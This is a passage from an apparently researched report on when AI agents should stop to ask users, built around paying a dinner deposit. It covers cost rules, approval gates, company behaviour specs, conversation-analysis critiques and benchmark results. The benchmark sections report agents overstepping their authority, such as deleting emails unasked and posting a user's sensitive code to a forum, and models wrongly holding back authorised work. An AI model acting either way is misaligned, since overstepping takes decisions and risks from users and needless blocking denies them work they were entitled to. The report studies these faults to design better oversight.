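The views are hardest to defend when every remaining venue wants a deposit and the last table will be gone within the hour. An agent that waits may leave 20 people without a dinner, and so fail to do what the user asked. It is still not allowed to pay the deposit under either the four conditions or the conversational norms. The user can prevent this problem by authorizing a deposit at the start, for example by adding "you can put down up to £200 if you have to".

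## The view that stakes and authority should decide when to ask

OpenAI advises that an agent should stop before an irreversible action, which is a simple rule about stakes. Some researchers would use stakes or formal authority alone to decide when an agent should ask. In one version, the agent weighs the harm a wrong guess could do against the disruption of asking. In the other, the people who deploy the agent decide in advance which actions always need approval.

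### Weighing a mistake against an interruption

Suppose an agent can either act on its best guess or ask the user first. Let *p* be the probability that the guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of asking, which includes the user's attention and any harm from the delay. Guessing has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Asking costs *c* for certain but avoids the loss, provided the user answers correctly. The agent should therefore ask when

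*p* × *L* > *c*

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites the computer scientist Eric Horvitz as an early example of this approach. Horvitz argued in 1999 that software should use decision theory to choose between acting and engaging the user. Later researchers refined how the drawbacks of asking are assessed. Scerri and colleagues (2002) accounted for uncertainty about how soon a person would respond, and Dong and colleagues (2026) include the mental effort a question requires.

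Invented numbers for the venue example show how the rule works. Suppose an interruption costs the user £5 worth of attention, and there is a 10% chance that the user would refuse the deposit if asked. If the deposit is refundable, a wrong guess costs only the trouble of cancelling, perhaps £4.

| Situation | Chance of a wrong guess | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Cost of asking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
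| Refundable deposit | 10% | £4 | £0.40 | £5 | Pay and report |
| Non-refundable deposit | 10% | £200 | £20 | £5 | Ask |
| Non-refundable deposit, user in meetings, table in demand | 10% | £200 | £20 | £25 | Pay without asking |

In the last row, waiting costs another £20 on average because another party may take the table. The agent then spends £200 of the user's money without permission, which the conversational norms rule out even when tables are scarce.

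The rule also gives an odd result when users answer carelessly. If approval fatigue means the user would catch only one unwanted payment in five, asking about the deposit saves an expected £4, which is less than the £5 cost of interrupting. Under the rule, the agent should then pay without asking, although a clearer question would be a better remedy.

Rough estimates are often good enough. With the £5 interruption, the agent should ask about the non-refundable deposit whenever the chance of a refusal is above 2.5%. It should never ask about the refundable one, because even if a refusal were certain, the mistake would cost less than the question. Precision matters most near the break-even point, where raising the estimate from 2% to 3% changes the agent's decision from paying the non-refundable deposit to asking first.

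### Several agents sharing one person

The cost of an interruption also depends on what else the user has to answer. The research on adjacency pairs couldn't settle whether an agent booking ten dinners should ask ten separate questions. Wang, Liu and Wang study a related problem, in which several agents work for one busy person. Their running example is a manager whose agents each handle a purchase and don't know the longest acceptable delivery time. They assume that:

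- Each agent has one task that lacks one piece of information, which may or may not be in existing records.
- In each period, an agent can search the records once or do one unit of work that doesn't need the missing information.
- The person is available in any period with a fixed probability, and answers at most one question at a time.
- An agent can keep working or searching after it asks, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer.
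- Answers and successful searches are always correct, and agents never act on a guess.

Delays, searches, notifications and answers all have costs, and the aim is to minimise the total.

Each failed search makes it less likely that the information is in the records at all. If *r* is the probability that it is there and *s* the probability that one search would then find it, the chance that the next search succeeds after *k* failures is

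*r* *s* (1 − *s*)^*k* / (1 − *r* + *r* (1 − *s*)^*k*)

With *r* at 0.6 and *s* at 0.5, this falls from 30% for the first search to 4% for the fifth and 2% for the sixth.

An agent that has finished all its other work needs only two thresholds, both of them counts of failed searches. One determines when it should ask. The other determines when it should stop searching while its question waits for an answer. In a worked example, each period of delay costs 1, each answer costs 1, each search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. An agent with a question pending should give up searching after five failures. When it should ask depends on the cost of notifying the person:

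| Cost of a notification | When to ask |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | At once |
| 3 | After one failed search |
| 8 | After three |
| 60 | After six |

At a penalty of 60, the agent searches longer before asking than it would if a question were already pending, because finding the answer still avoids a notification.

Wang, Liu and Wang prove that having other work to do can give an agent more reason to ask. Suppose a notification also costs 1, one search shows whether the records hold the answer, and there is a 50% chance that they do. With nothing else to do, the agent should search first and ask only if that fails, so the person has to answer half the time. With one unit of other work left, the agent should ask immediately, then work while the person answers if they are available and search if they are not. The person then has to answer 75% of the time.

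This happens because searching takes time away from the agent's work, while waiting for an answer doesn't. In this simple case, the effect appears only if the records have a 42% to 52.5% chance of holding the answer. But when the researchers allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

Suppose the agent planning the dinner doesn't know the budget per head. If it still has six venues to compare, it should ask now and keep comparing while it waits. If it has compared them all, it should first check what the last team dinner cost. This supports the asynchronous questions OpenAI has built. It also means that how rarely an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses someone's attention.

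When several agents have questions for the same person, the best order for answering them can depend on the whole queue. In one example, the person should answer an urgent question before a less urgent one, but adding a third question that only the person can answer reverses that order. The agent with the urgent question has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself, so it should search while the person starts on the others.

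Wang, Liu and Wang therefore propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum, and it cost 18 to 31% less than simple rules such as always asking. In a test where language-model agents chose suppliers, the policy had the lowest or joint-lowest average cost in all four settings. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, it cost 11% less than a policy that ignored the other tasks. The 11% figure comes from only ten sets of tasks, whose results varied widely, although the model predicted a similar saving of 9.4%.

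The model's assumptions leave out much of the deposit problem. Its agents never guess, so it can't compare asking with guessing, and the researchers name guessing as the next thing to add. People also tend to answer several questions in one sitting, which would favour putting the ten deposit questions in one message. A search can find permission to pay only if the user has already given it somewhere.

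### Estimating how unclear a request is

To use the inequality, an agent needs a value for *p*. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that an agent's single confidence score can be low because the task is hard, in which case the agent should proceed carefully, or because the request is unclear, in which case it should ask. He therefore has the agent report two scores at every step, one for how unclear the request is and one for its confidence in the next action. The agent reports the first score before choosing an action, and asks for clarification if that score is 0.5 or higher.

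Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half the requests. On the household tasks, using the two numbers instead of a single confidence score improved a combined measure of missed and unnecessary questions by 73%. But GPT-5.1 still asked about only a tenth of the unclear shopping requests. Average success across all the tests, including some without altered requests, fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. A drop that small may be partly chance, but Matsnev also found that agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear.

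The confidence scores are a bigger problem for the inequality. GPT-5.1's stated confidence was higher than its actual success rate with every method on every set of tasks, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. An agent that is similarly overconfident about the user's wishes could put the chance of a refusal at 2% when the actual chance is 20%, and so pay the deposit.

A different approach trains a model to ask more useful questions. In Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, the questions come from a small separate model. During training, its reward is the increase in the probability it gives to the user's true goal once it has the answer:

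reward = log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)

The researchers average this over the words and word fragments of the goal, so that long goals don't count for more. The question "This Friday or next?" earns a reward if the answer rules out the wrong date. Asking nothing earns zero, so a useless question earns no more than silence. The simulated user gives details only in reply to a specific question, so the model can't earn a reward by asking "Is there anything else I should know?"

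They trained it on retail tasks and tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Averaged over five agent models, success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 0.3 extra steps per task. A larger model without this training asked about twice as many questions and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. Allowing more questions raised success up to a point, then success levelled off or fell. Success rose most on the airline tasks, by 5.4 percentage points, but with only 50 tasks that is fewer than three more successes per agent.

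Information gain leaves out the loss *L*, so a question about the shape of the table could receive as much reward as one about the deposit. The question model also acts only after the agent has used a tool and seen the result, which is too late if the action is irreversible, as with the payment form. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed system would also have to decide whether a question is worth the burden on the user.

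### Fixed gates for risky actions

The other version of this view relies on software outside the model instead of the agent's own estimates. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that training, tests and product metrics all reward agents for proceeding, even when they lack the information or authority they need. They propose that this software check for three kinds of gap before an action goes ahead.

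A **specification gap** occurs when an action needs a detail that nobody has supplied. If a user tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus", the agent may not know which Sarah, how much or why. The tool's list of required fields determines what is missing, regardless of what the model infers the user meant. The agent should ask only for the missing details and say what it will do once it has them.

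A verification gap occurs when the agent can't confirm something it is relying on or can't tell whether its last action worked. The agent should make one limited check, then continue if that settles the matter or hand over to a person if it doesn't.

An authority gap exists when the next step would make a binding commitment or a high-impact change that the user hasn't explicitly approved. The agent should then prepare everything, state exactly what it is about to do, and wait for approval.

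The venue booking could involve all three gaps. The booking form requires an exact number of guests, but the user said "about 20". The deposit is an authority gap. If the payment page freezes after the agent submits the £200, the agent has a verification gap, and it should check for a confirmation before trying again, since it could pay twice. The conversational norms are little help with the frozen page, because the user has no decision to make.

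Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the organisation that deploys the agent to decide which actions count as high-impact, and to attach that decision to particular tools. They have three reasons for not leaving it to the model's reading of the request:

- The model can misjudge what is sensitive.
- Someone can manipulate the model into treating a risky action as routine.
- Where to require approval is often a legal, commercial or operational choice, which should be explicit and consistent.

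A check outside the model also works even when the model has lost or misread text. An approval requirement for deleting email, for example, would have applied to OpenClaw even without Summer Yue's instruction to wait.

The researchers tested the checks on seven models in 144 simulated scenarios about personnel records and computer systems. The checks blocked 87.5 to 91% of hazardous actions and let the agents complete 75 to 92% of tasks that users had properly authorised. Written instructions to be careful had much less predictable effects. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 authorised tasks without such instructions but only one with them, because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. With the checks, it completed 22. The completion rates are rough because there were only 24 authorised tasks.

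Even with a gate, something has to judge whether the user has approved the action. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give this job to a separate model. They argue that it should see only the user's latest message, which makes it harder to manipulate, but in their experiment it received the whole conversation. Providing the whole conversation is better, because if the latest message is "yes", nobody can tell what it approves without seeing the question it answers, as the research on adjacency pairs would predict.

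Gates are also hard to attach to some tools. A payment service has one obvious place for a check, but an agent using a web browser may use the same click command to enlarge a photograph and to submit a payment. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recognise a similar problem for organisations with hundreds of different tools, where people with the right expertise would have to write the rules for each tool.

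OpenAI already offers controls of this kind in dots, its always-on agents. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users can set custom rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. Custom rules let users place some of the gates themselves, which suits a personal assistant better than a company-wide policy does.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

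OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and both combine comparisons of the downsides of different choices with questions of authority. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models should use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

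In the previous version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version more detailed than the old one. Under the new version, the model should check with users when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection, or when an opportunity has come up that they might want. It also should not get around a restriction by delegating the action, so a booking agent that isn't allowed to pay a deposit can't have a second agent pay it.

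OpenAI requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. But OpenAI also moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the "root" level to the "user" level, so users can now override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. For the dinner, the change means a user could tell the agent it needn't report every email it sends to a restaurant.

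The revision also covers cases where the model can predict the user's choice. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can mention the possible regret, but should not treat its prediction "as a decision the user has already made". This is close to the conversational view and conflicts with deciding only by weighing the likely consequences. Even if an agent is 98% sure the user would pay the deposit, the user hasn't agreed to it.

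OpenAI says its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026), so the Spec is better evidence of OpenAI's aims than of what an agent will do.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on character and less on rules, as Mowshowitz notes. In the January 2026 version, whether Claude should pause depends largely on whether the pause is worth the delay. Waiting for a person can take a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to ask without stopping, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It should take special care before a potentially destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. Authority also matters, since Claude should not take high-stakes actions on its own that the people it works for have prohibited, or would prohibit if asked. This last rule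 uses a prediction about the user only to rule an action out, so expecting the user to say yes to the deposit wouldn't be enough to permit it.

### Harmless decisions that belong to the user

Suppose a colleague emails the user to ask whether partners can come to the dinner, and the agent sees the message. The venue has room, and most teams would say yes. A wrong answer would cause little harm, so under the inequality the agent should reply. A gate would probably let the reply through too, because nobody lists a short email to a colleague as a high-impact action. But the colleague asked the user, who is hosting the dinner and has the right to decide who comes. The agent should pass the question on, or draft a reply for the user to approve.

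| Decision | Cost calculation | Gate on all payments | Conversational norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two similar rooms | Choose | Choose | Choose |
| Paying a refundable deposit | Pay and report | Ask | Usually pay and report |
| Paying a non-refundable deposit | Ask, unless waiting costs too much | Ask | Ask |
| Telling a colleague that partners can come | Reply | Reply | Leave it to the user |

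Someone who favours the calculation can answer that *L* should include the user's annoyance at losing a decision that was theirs. That would give the right result for the email, but the agent would first need to use the norms to establish that the decision was the user's. It would also be hard to choose a value for the annoyance. If the value is small, the disruption of asking on a busy Friday can still outweigh it, and if it is very large, the calculation works just like a gate.

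Organisations can also add gates, for example on any reply to a question addressed to the user personally. Each new gate adds approval prompts, including some for decisions the user would gladly have left to the agent. A gate on all payments already stops the agent over a refundable £10 deposit. A spending limit would reduce the prompts for payments, but not for other actions.

The conversational norms have the opposite weakness. Under them, the user should decide about both the partners and the deposit, but they offer no way to weigh a slightly awkward email against the loss of £200. An agent that could get only one question answered before the user's next meeting would need to estimate how bad each mistake would be to know that it should ask about the deposit.

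Cost estimates are also useful once the user has delegated a decision. Suppose an agent has permission to put down up to £200 for a dinner, and the best venue requires a non-refundable deposit while the second-best offers free cancellation. The agent still has to judge whether the best venue is worth the risk, and it can reasonably do so by weighing the chance that the dinner is cancelled against how much better that venue is.

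## The view that conversational norms do not carry over to machines

Some of the scholars who know the norms of conversation best doubt that an AI agent could follow them. In their view, people manage turns and repair misunderstandings by watching each other closely and holding each other to account, and machines are poorly placed to do either. Someone who thinks an agent should run until its task is done, or stop only before risky actions, need not share this doubt.

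### Suchman and the photocopier

The best-known study behind this view began as Lucy Suchman's doctoral dissertation in anthropology, as she recalls in *Talk with Machines, Redux* (Suchman, 2021). She was working at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in the early 1980s. Users had complained that one of the company's photocopiers was too complicated, which puzzled its designers. Suchman agreed with the users after watching new ones in offices for about 20 hours, but the machine confused her as much as it did them. So she filmed people trying the copier for the first time with a computerised help system attached. Her report on the recordings, *Plans and Situated Actions*, became a book in 1987.

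The help system asked users about the job, picked a plan from their answers and displayed it a few instructions at a time. Sensors registered some user actions, such as closing a cover, and the display then advanced. The system couldn't hear the users or detect what was on a page.

In one recording, two users want two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier needs loose pages for this, so they first make a loose master copy. The final copies come out with the pages in the wrong order, and the users start again, keeping the master copy. The display shows an instruction to copy the bound document. One of them expects the copier to move on "after it realizes that we've done all that", but eight seconds pass and nothing happens. They reopen the job description, leave it unchanged and get the same instruction. One of them opens and closes part of the machine in the hope that "it'll think we're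 done", but this fails too. Finally, they change their answer to whether the document is bound from yes to no.

Anyone in the room would have known that the master copy existed, because the users kept saying so. The help system had only their original answers and the state of the covers. Suchman found that users nevertheless read its behaviour much as they would read a person's:

| What the display did | How users took it | What happened in one recording |
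|---|---|---|
| Changed to a different instruction | Their last action was right | They had closed the wrong part, which sent the display back a step, and they took the old instruction for the next one |
| Stayed the same | Their last action was wrong or unfinished | After 15 seconds they reread the instruction and saw that they had removed the originals instead of the copies |
| Went back to an instruction they recognised | They should repeat the step, or something had gone wrong | They repeated the steps and found the cover they had missed |

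The top row matters most for agents. If a user writes "I meant the 19th" and the agent goes on to compare menus, the user will assume that it has changed the date. An agent that has changed the date should say so, because the user can't tell from the menu comparison whether it did.

A current agent has far more evidence than the copier did, since it can read what the user types and what its tools return. But the agent and the user still have different evidence. The team may have agreed over lunch to move the dinner, and the agent will have no record of that unless somebody wrote it down. The user hasn't seen the dozen web pages the agent has read. When compaction removed Summer Yue's instruction to wait, she and OpenClaw were also acting on different evidence, and she had no way to see that.

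Suchman also gives a reason to doubt that an agent has turns at all. In an example she takes from Charles Goodwin, John says he took a course and stops for half a second. Ann asks "In how to quit?" just as John adds "which I really recommend". Ann took the silence as the end of John's turn, while John treated it as a pause within his turn. Neither is wrong, because speaker and listener determine together where a turn ends. In a system like Codex, the software alone determines this. An agent's turn is therefore only analogous to a person's, and findings about how people time and negotiate their turns don't apply to it without further argument.

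### Rules that people answer for

The sociologist Graham Button made a more fundamental objection in *Going up a blind alley* (1990), a response to researchers who had started to write the rules of conversation into computer programs. *Computer Rules, Conversational Rules* (Chapman, 1992) states the argument clearly. A program contains its rules explicitly, and they produce the machine's behaviour, so the machine can't break them. The rules of conversation differ on all three points. Most people couldn't say how they use their gaze to pick the next speaker in a group of three. The rules don't cause people's behaviour, and they still apply to people who break them. If you refuse to shake hands with someone you have just met, the rule about shaking hands entitles them to think you rude.

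Button concluded that writing conversational rules into a program turns them into something else, and that computers can't converse even in principle. *On the nature of rules and conversation*, a later article in the journal *AI & Society*, disputes his position. In an early reply, *Does Conversation Analysis Have a Role in Computational Linguistics?*, Hirst thought a program could store the rules as statements to consult and deliberately invoke. Chapman answers that the problem remains, because the program still can't break the rules it uses to decide.

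Chapman accepts Button's criticism of the programs but not his conclusion about computers. His counterexample is Ethernet, a way of connecting computers on a local network. Only one computer may transmit at a time, but no computer stores that rule. Storing it wouldn't help, since none of them can know when another is about to start. Two sometimes transmit at once and garble each other's messages, then both detect the collision and try again. The rule doesn't produce the computers' behaviour, but it still applies when they break it. Ethernet lacks the force of a social norm, which Chapman regards as the hard part. He suggests that a system might acquire it by explaining its actions, repairing misunderstandings and negotiating over where the trouble lies.

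Language models weaken Button's argument further, though this is an inference because he was writing about hand-coded programs. Nobody writes turn-taking rules into a model's network. The model learns patterns from text, and it can break an explicit rule in its instructions. Button's description still fits the harness, which ends turns by a fixed rule.

It is harder to make an agent accountable. When Yue challenged OpenClaw, it apologised and saved a new rule, which is roughly what a person would do. But people who ignore an instruction like hers know they may lose a job or a friend, while the agent lost nothing. If anyone answers for an agent that pays an unwanted deposit, it will be the company that built it or the user who set it to work. In practice, a conversational norm for agents is a requirement on the people who design them, and Button's objection does not rule out that use.

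### Who does the work of repair

Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, apply a similar argument to ChatGPT. They distinguish producing fitting text from understanding it, and argue that chatbots manage well in dialogue because their users do the understanding. Their data are three excerpts from their own test dialogues with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

In one test they wrote "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke". The chatbot assumed that the violin had broken and didn't ask which object they meant. They then tried several versions of the next message. When they wrote that they had meant the bottle and not the violin, the chatbot apologised and got the story right. When they wrote that "the other thing" had broken and left pieces of glass, it also apologised, but then wrongly described somebody dropping a bottle. When they mentioned the glass without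 correcting anything, it switched to the bottle without acknowledging the change.

In another test they asked whether 9791 is a prime number, which it is. The chatbot said no and gave as proof the fact that 97 times 101 is 9797. When they asked whether it was sure, it apologised and gave the right answer. When they asked again, it apologised again and went back to the wrong answer, citing the same multiplication.

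Pütz and Esposito conclude that the chatbot can take part in repair without grasping what the repair is about, and that it is right only by accident. Three excerpts from an old model can't support such a general claim. GPT-4o, for instance, almost never abandoned a correct answer to a solvable maths problem when researchers challenged it. The reasoning is also lopsided, because it counts failures as evidence against understanding but dismisses successes as luck. Conversation analysts don't hold people to this standard. As Pütz and Esposito themselves note, people keep talking as long as nothing suggests a misunderstanding, without checking what the other person is actually thinking.

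Their observation that it falls to the human to notice trouble is better founded. In the violin and prime-number tests, the human noticed the problem and the chatbot responded to the complaint. People may also fail to notice. Suchman retells an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked someone they took for a counsellor yes-or-no questions about their personal problems and received random answers. The students still found consistent advice in the answers, and when two answers clashed, they decided that the counsellor had changed his mind or had some deeper purpose.

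The risk is greater with agents, because a user who first sees the work in a fluent final report may explain away any inconsistencies.

### People who adapt to the machine

*Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) examines how people talk when a voice agent is listening. It uses 100 recorded encounters with the robot Pepper in a French museum in 2022, and 11 recordings from 2025 of people in Brittany using ChatGPT's voice mode. Both systems appear to treat a silence after speech as the end of a turn, and they respond to any speech they detect, even if it was meant for someone else.

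Emma, who has lost her central vision, had never used a voice agent. She pointed a phone at a newspaper and asked ChatGPT to read it. When it paused, she said something like "okay" or "yes", as people do to show that they are listening. Five times ChatGPT started to speak again and then broke off, because the software had treated her response as a new turn. After the fifth, she clicked her tongue and twisted her mouth, as if she had made a mistake. She gave no more of these responses in the remaining minutes, and the interruptions stopped.

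More experienced users avoided the problem from the start. In one case, Cédric was learning a card game from ChatGPT with two friends at the table. ChatGPT said that players usually start with ten cards. One friend mouthed "three" and held up three fingers, and the other whispered. Cédric then told ChatGPT that they would rather play with three, and it replied that three was perfect to start with.

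Rudaz and colleagues analysed only three excerpts in detail, one with Pepper and two with ChatGPT, so they can't say how common such cases are. The difficulty mostly doesn't arise with agents that users type to, because sending a message shows whom it is for. A related difficulty remains when a user types "ok" under a progress report. The user may mean only that they have read it, but an agent that takes every message as an instruction could treat the "ok" as permission to make a payment.

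The reverse also happens, when a machine fails to recognize that somebody is correcting it. In *Some Conversational Challenges of Talking with Machines*, Stuart Reeves describes trying to add an all-day workshop to his calendar through an Amazon Echo speaker. The Echo proposed the wrong time and asked if that was right. Reeves said "no", paused briefly and began to give the correct hours, but the Echo cut in to say it had cancelled the event.

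Users don't always treat these systems as partners in talk, either. Klowait and Erofeeva (2026), in *Nonhuman situational enmeshments*, analysed video of people using ChatGPT and found that they switched between treating it as a humanlike partner and as a static document. Research by the linguist Ryan Ka Yau Lai suggests the same. In an example that Pope reports in *Why ChatGPT still can't hold a conversation*, a user greets ChatGPT with "Hey" and makes a request, then sends almost the same request again with one word changed. When the result needs correcting, the user drops the greeting and orders a revision.

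The switching complicates the idea that a question makes an answer due. Someone who ignores a colleague's question owes an explanation, but few users would feel they owed one to an agent, any more than they would for closing a document. The obligation therefore falls mainly on the agent. It should answer the user and wait for any decision that belongs to the user, but it can't count on the user to feel bound to reply.

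### Courts, clinics and shop counters

Even if machines could converse, casual conversation might be the wrong model for delegated work. Many institutions fix in advance who may do what. Suchman explains that in court, the examining lawyer asks the questions and the witness has to answer them. She also cites a study of medical consultations in which 99% of what doctors said took the form of questions. After each answer, the lawyer or doctor takes the next turn and so keeps control of the subject.

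That control can do harm. Doctors often complain that patients hold back an important symptom until the visit is nearly over. Beckman and Frankel, whose 1983 work Suchman describes, traced the problem to the doctors, who started testing explanations as soon as a patient mentioned any symptom and so left little chance to mention another. An agent that opens with a string of questions about date, headcount and budget acts like those doctors, and the user may never mention that two of the guests use wheelchairs. Showing the user a shortlist early would give them a chance to say so.

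Conversational norms also vary with culture. The timing of answers differs only modestly between languages, but that is little evidence of who may decide or how people hint at a refusal. On those matters, the research most relevant to agents studied British families, callers and clinics, and Finnish church workers. Okada (2024), in *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, summarises Brown and Levinson's theory that politeness depends on power, social distance and risk, and partly on culture. "That might be a little expensive" could be a firm no from one user and an idle remark from another. An agent is safer asking for a plain answer about money than inferring one from tone.

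Some conversational structures stay the same across settings, so variation in norms doesn't invalidate the whole approach. Suchman treats courtroom and clinical talk as modifications of ordinary conversation, and she also gives an example from commerce. A customer phones to order more paint, and the supplier asks how many tubes. Before answering, the customer asks the price and then which size of tube it covers. He then says he will ring back once he has worked out how many he needs. He never answers the supplier's question, but he explains why, so he evidently still thought he owed an answer. The call is much closer to delegated work than a chat between friends is, and its insertion sequences work as they do in ordinary conversation.

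### What a machine can borrow

Schegloff remarked, in a passage Suchman quotes, that even a telephone answering machine is "constructed on social, and not only mechanical, principles". It answers the caller's summons, plays instructions on when to speak, and beeps to mark the start of the caller's turn. The machine understands nothing, and the norm of answering a summons does not explain how its motor works, but its designers followed that norm because callers do.

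The best reply to the sceptics is that rules taken from conversation analysis may still make a system easier to use. Chapman considers this an engineering question that only testing can settle. An agent's questions can also matter even if it isn't a true conversationalist. Okada notes that Sacks did not count asking somebody the time, with no greeting, as a real conversation, yet the question still calls for an answer.

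Conversation analysis is also a method for studying how people interact with AI. In *Conversation analysis for artificial intelligence*, Waring and Lee (2026) review studies that use it this way and describe the challenges. Their review supports studying these encounters closely, which Suchman or Rudaz would hardly oppose, but it doesn't by itself show that designers should build human norms into agents. Reeves is warier of that step, warning that applying findings about people directly to machines can hide what is new in the encounter. In *Conversation considered harmful?* (2019), he also points out that it is unclear what a "conversational" interface is supposed to be.

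Emma's recording only partly supports the claim, common among defenders of the norms, that users hold machines to them regardless of what the machine understands. She said "okay" to the phone out of habit, but stopped within minutes, once the habit got in her way. People seem much less willing to give up norms that protect their right to decide. Claude Code's users were well used to talking to software, but they still objected when it stopped waiting for their answers. If this difference holds up, designers can safely ignore much of the fine detail of human talk, such as quick replies and murmurs of attention, but should keep the rule that an agent waits for the user to answer a question about the user's money.

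The sceptics are still right that following the rule does not show that an agent understands. Okada found that non-expert users often held mistaken beliefs about the system and treated it as humanlike, which can lead them to trust it too much. An agent that asks about the deposit considerately and naturally may leave its user confident that it has also understood the date, the headcount and the cancellation terms. This is another reason for the agent to state those details in its question, and for the payment tool to enforce the wait.

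## Whether agents stop in the right places

The disagreement described so far is partly about facts. Developers who want agents to run until the task is done think agents over-ask, meaning that they stop to consult the user when they should act. People who favour approval gates or conversational norms worry more that agents under-ask, meaning that they make decisions that belong to the user. Several research teams measured one or both faults in 2026, and some also checked whether agents' questions helped.

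### How often agents go beyond the request

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user called Emily who asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotional emails. This resembles the OpenClaw inbox incident, except that Emily loses nothing she wanted, so a safety test that looks only for harm would pass the agent.

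AuthorizationBench is built from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. For each case, the benchmark lists the user's request, what would complete it, and which actions would go beyond the request. Its 286 tasks are variations on these cases, with different settings, stakes and pressure on the agent. The agent can always complete the task within its instructions, but nothing blocks the forbidden actions. In one task, a user asks for help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult a forum. In one run of that task, the agent posted sensitive code there from the user's account, then reported the correct fix.

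Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The models exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol set-up to 26.6% for one GLM 5.3 set-up. Extra reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high), and the models overstepped about as often when they completed the task as when they didn't.

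The agents were not reliably more careful when more was at stake. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the forbidden action would do direct harm and in 20.8% where it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They also overstepped more under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so defences against attackers would miss much of the problem.

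Agents should overstep less often on ordinary errands than the one task in five that Zhang and colleagues say users can expect. Every task they tested is derived from a case where an agent did overstep, and each puts the agent under some pressure to do it again. But the count covers only the actions the researchers listed in advance, so it may miss other oversteps.

The agents could ask a simulated user questions at any time, and did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs where they asked a question, compared with 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area.

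The comparison is weaker evidence that asking prevents overreach than it looks. The researchers counted any question asked before the task was complete, whatever its subject and even if the agent had already overstepped. The simulated user also replied whenever asked and refused every proposal that went too far. Real people are less dependable, as Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command in a permission prompt showed.

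### Errors in both directions

An agent could do well on AuthorizationBench by asking about everything, because the benchmark doesn't penalize needless questions. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) counts both stopping needlessly and failing to stop as errors. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios independently, and the majority label was used as the reference answer.

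The ten models acted in 20% to 59% of the scenarios where the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of those where the students would have acted. Acting too readily was the larger problem for nine of the ten. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrongly acted in 54.8% of cases and wrongly held back in 19.4%. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at 20.2% and 29.0%. Some of these errors are matters of opinion, since the students split two to one on nearly half the scenarios that had a majority label.

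Most scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the same calendar change follows either "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" or a request to review the calendar for conflicts and report back. The models acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user hadn't asked for the action. The request made less difference to the students' choices, and a majority of them still favoured acting in eight of the twelve cases where nobody had requested the action.

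The models acted 17 to 63 points less often when an action was irreversible, but whether other people would see the result had almost no effect. The second result is worrying for an agent about to email 20 colleagues a date, though Pochampally built each feature from only three families of scenarios.

Models did worse when they had to carry out the tasks themselves. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools and no longer showed the model a proposed action. Every model asked the user less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but asked a question in only 4.2% of the tasks, though it could have asked in all of them. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is uncertain. Plausibly, the question "should this action proceed?" makes it clear that there is a decision to make, while an agent filling in a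 payment form has to notice that for itself.

This gap may help explain why researchers disagree about whether models are too timid or too bold. Pochampally describes another benchmark, SteerBench-Work, in which models judged actions they were shown and wrongly held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through. In two tests of coding agents, UnderSpecBench and OverEager, the agents often went beyond vague instructions. The difference between judging and acting can't be the whole explanation, though, since most models in DelegationBench leaned towards acting even when they were only judging.

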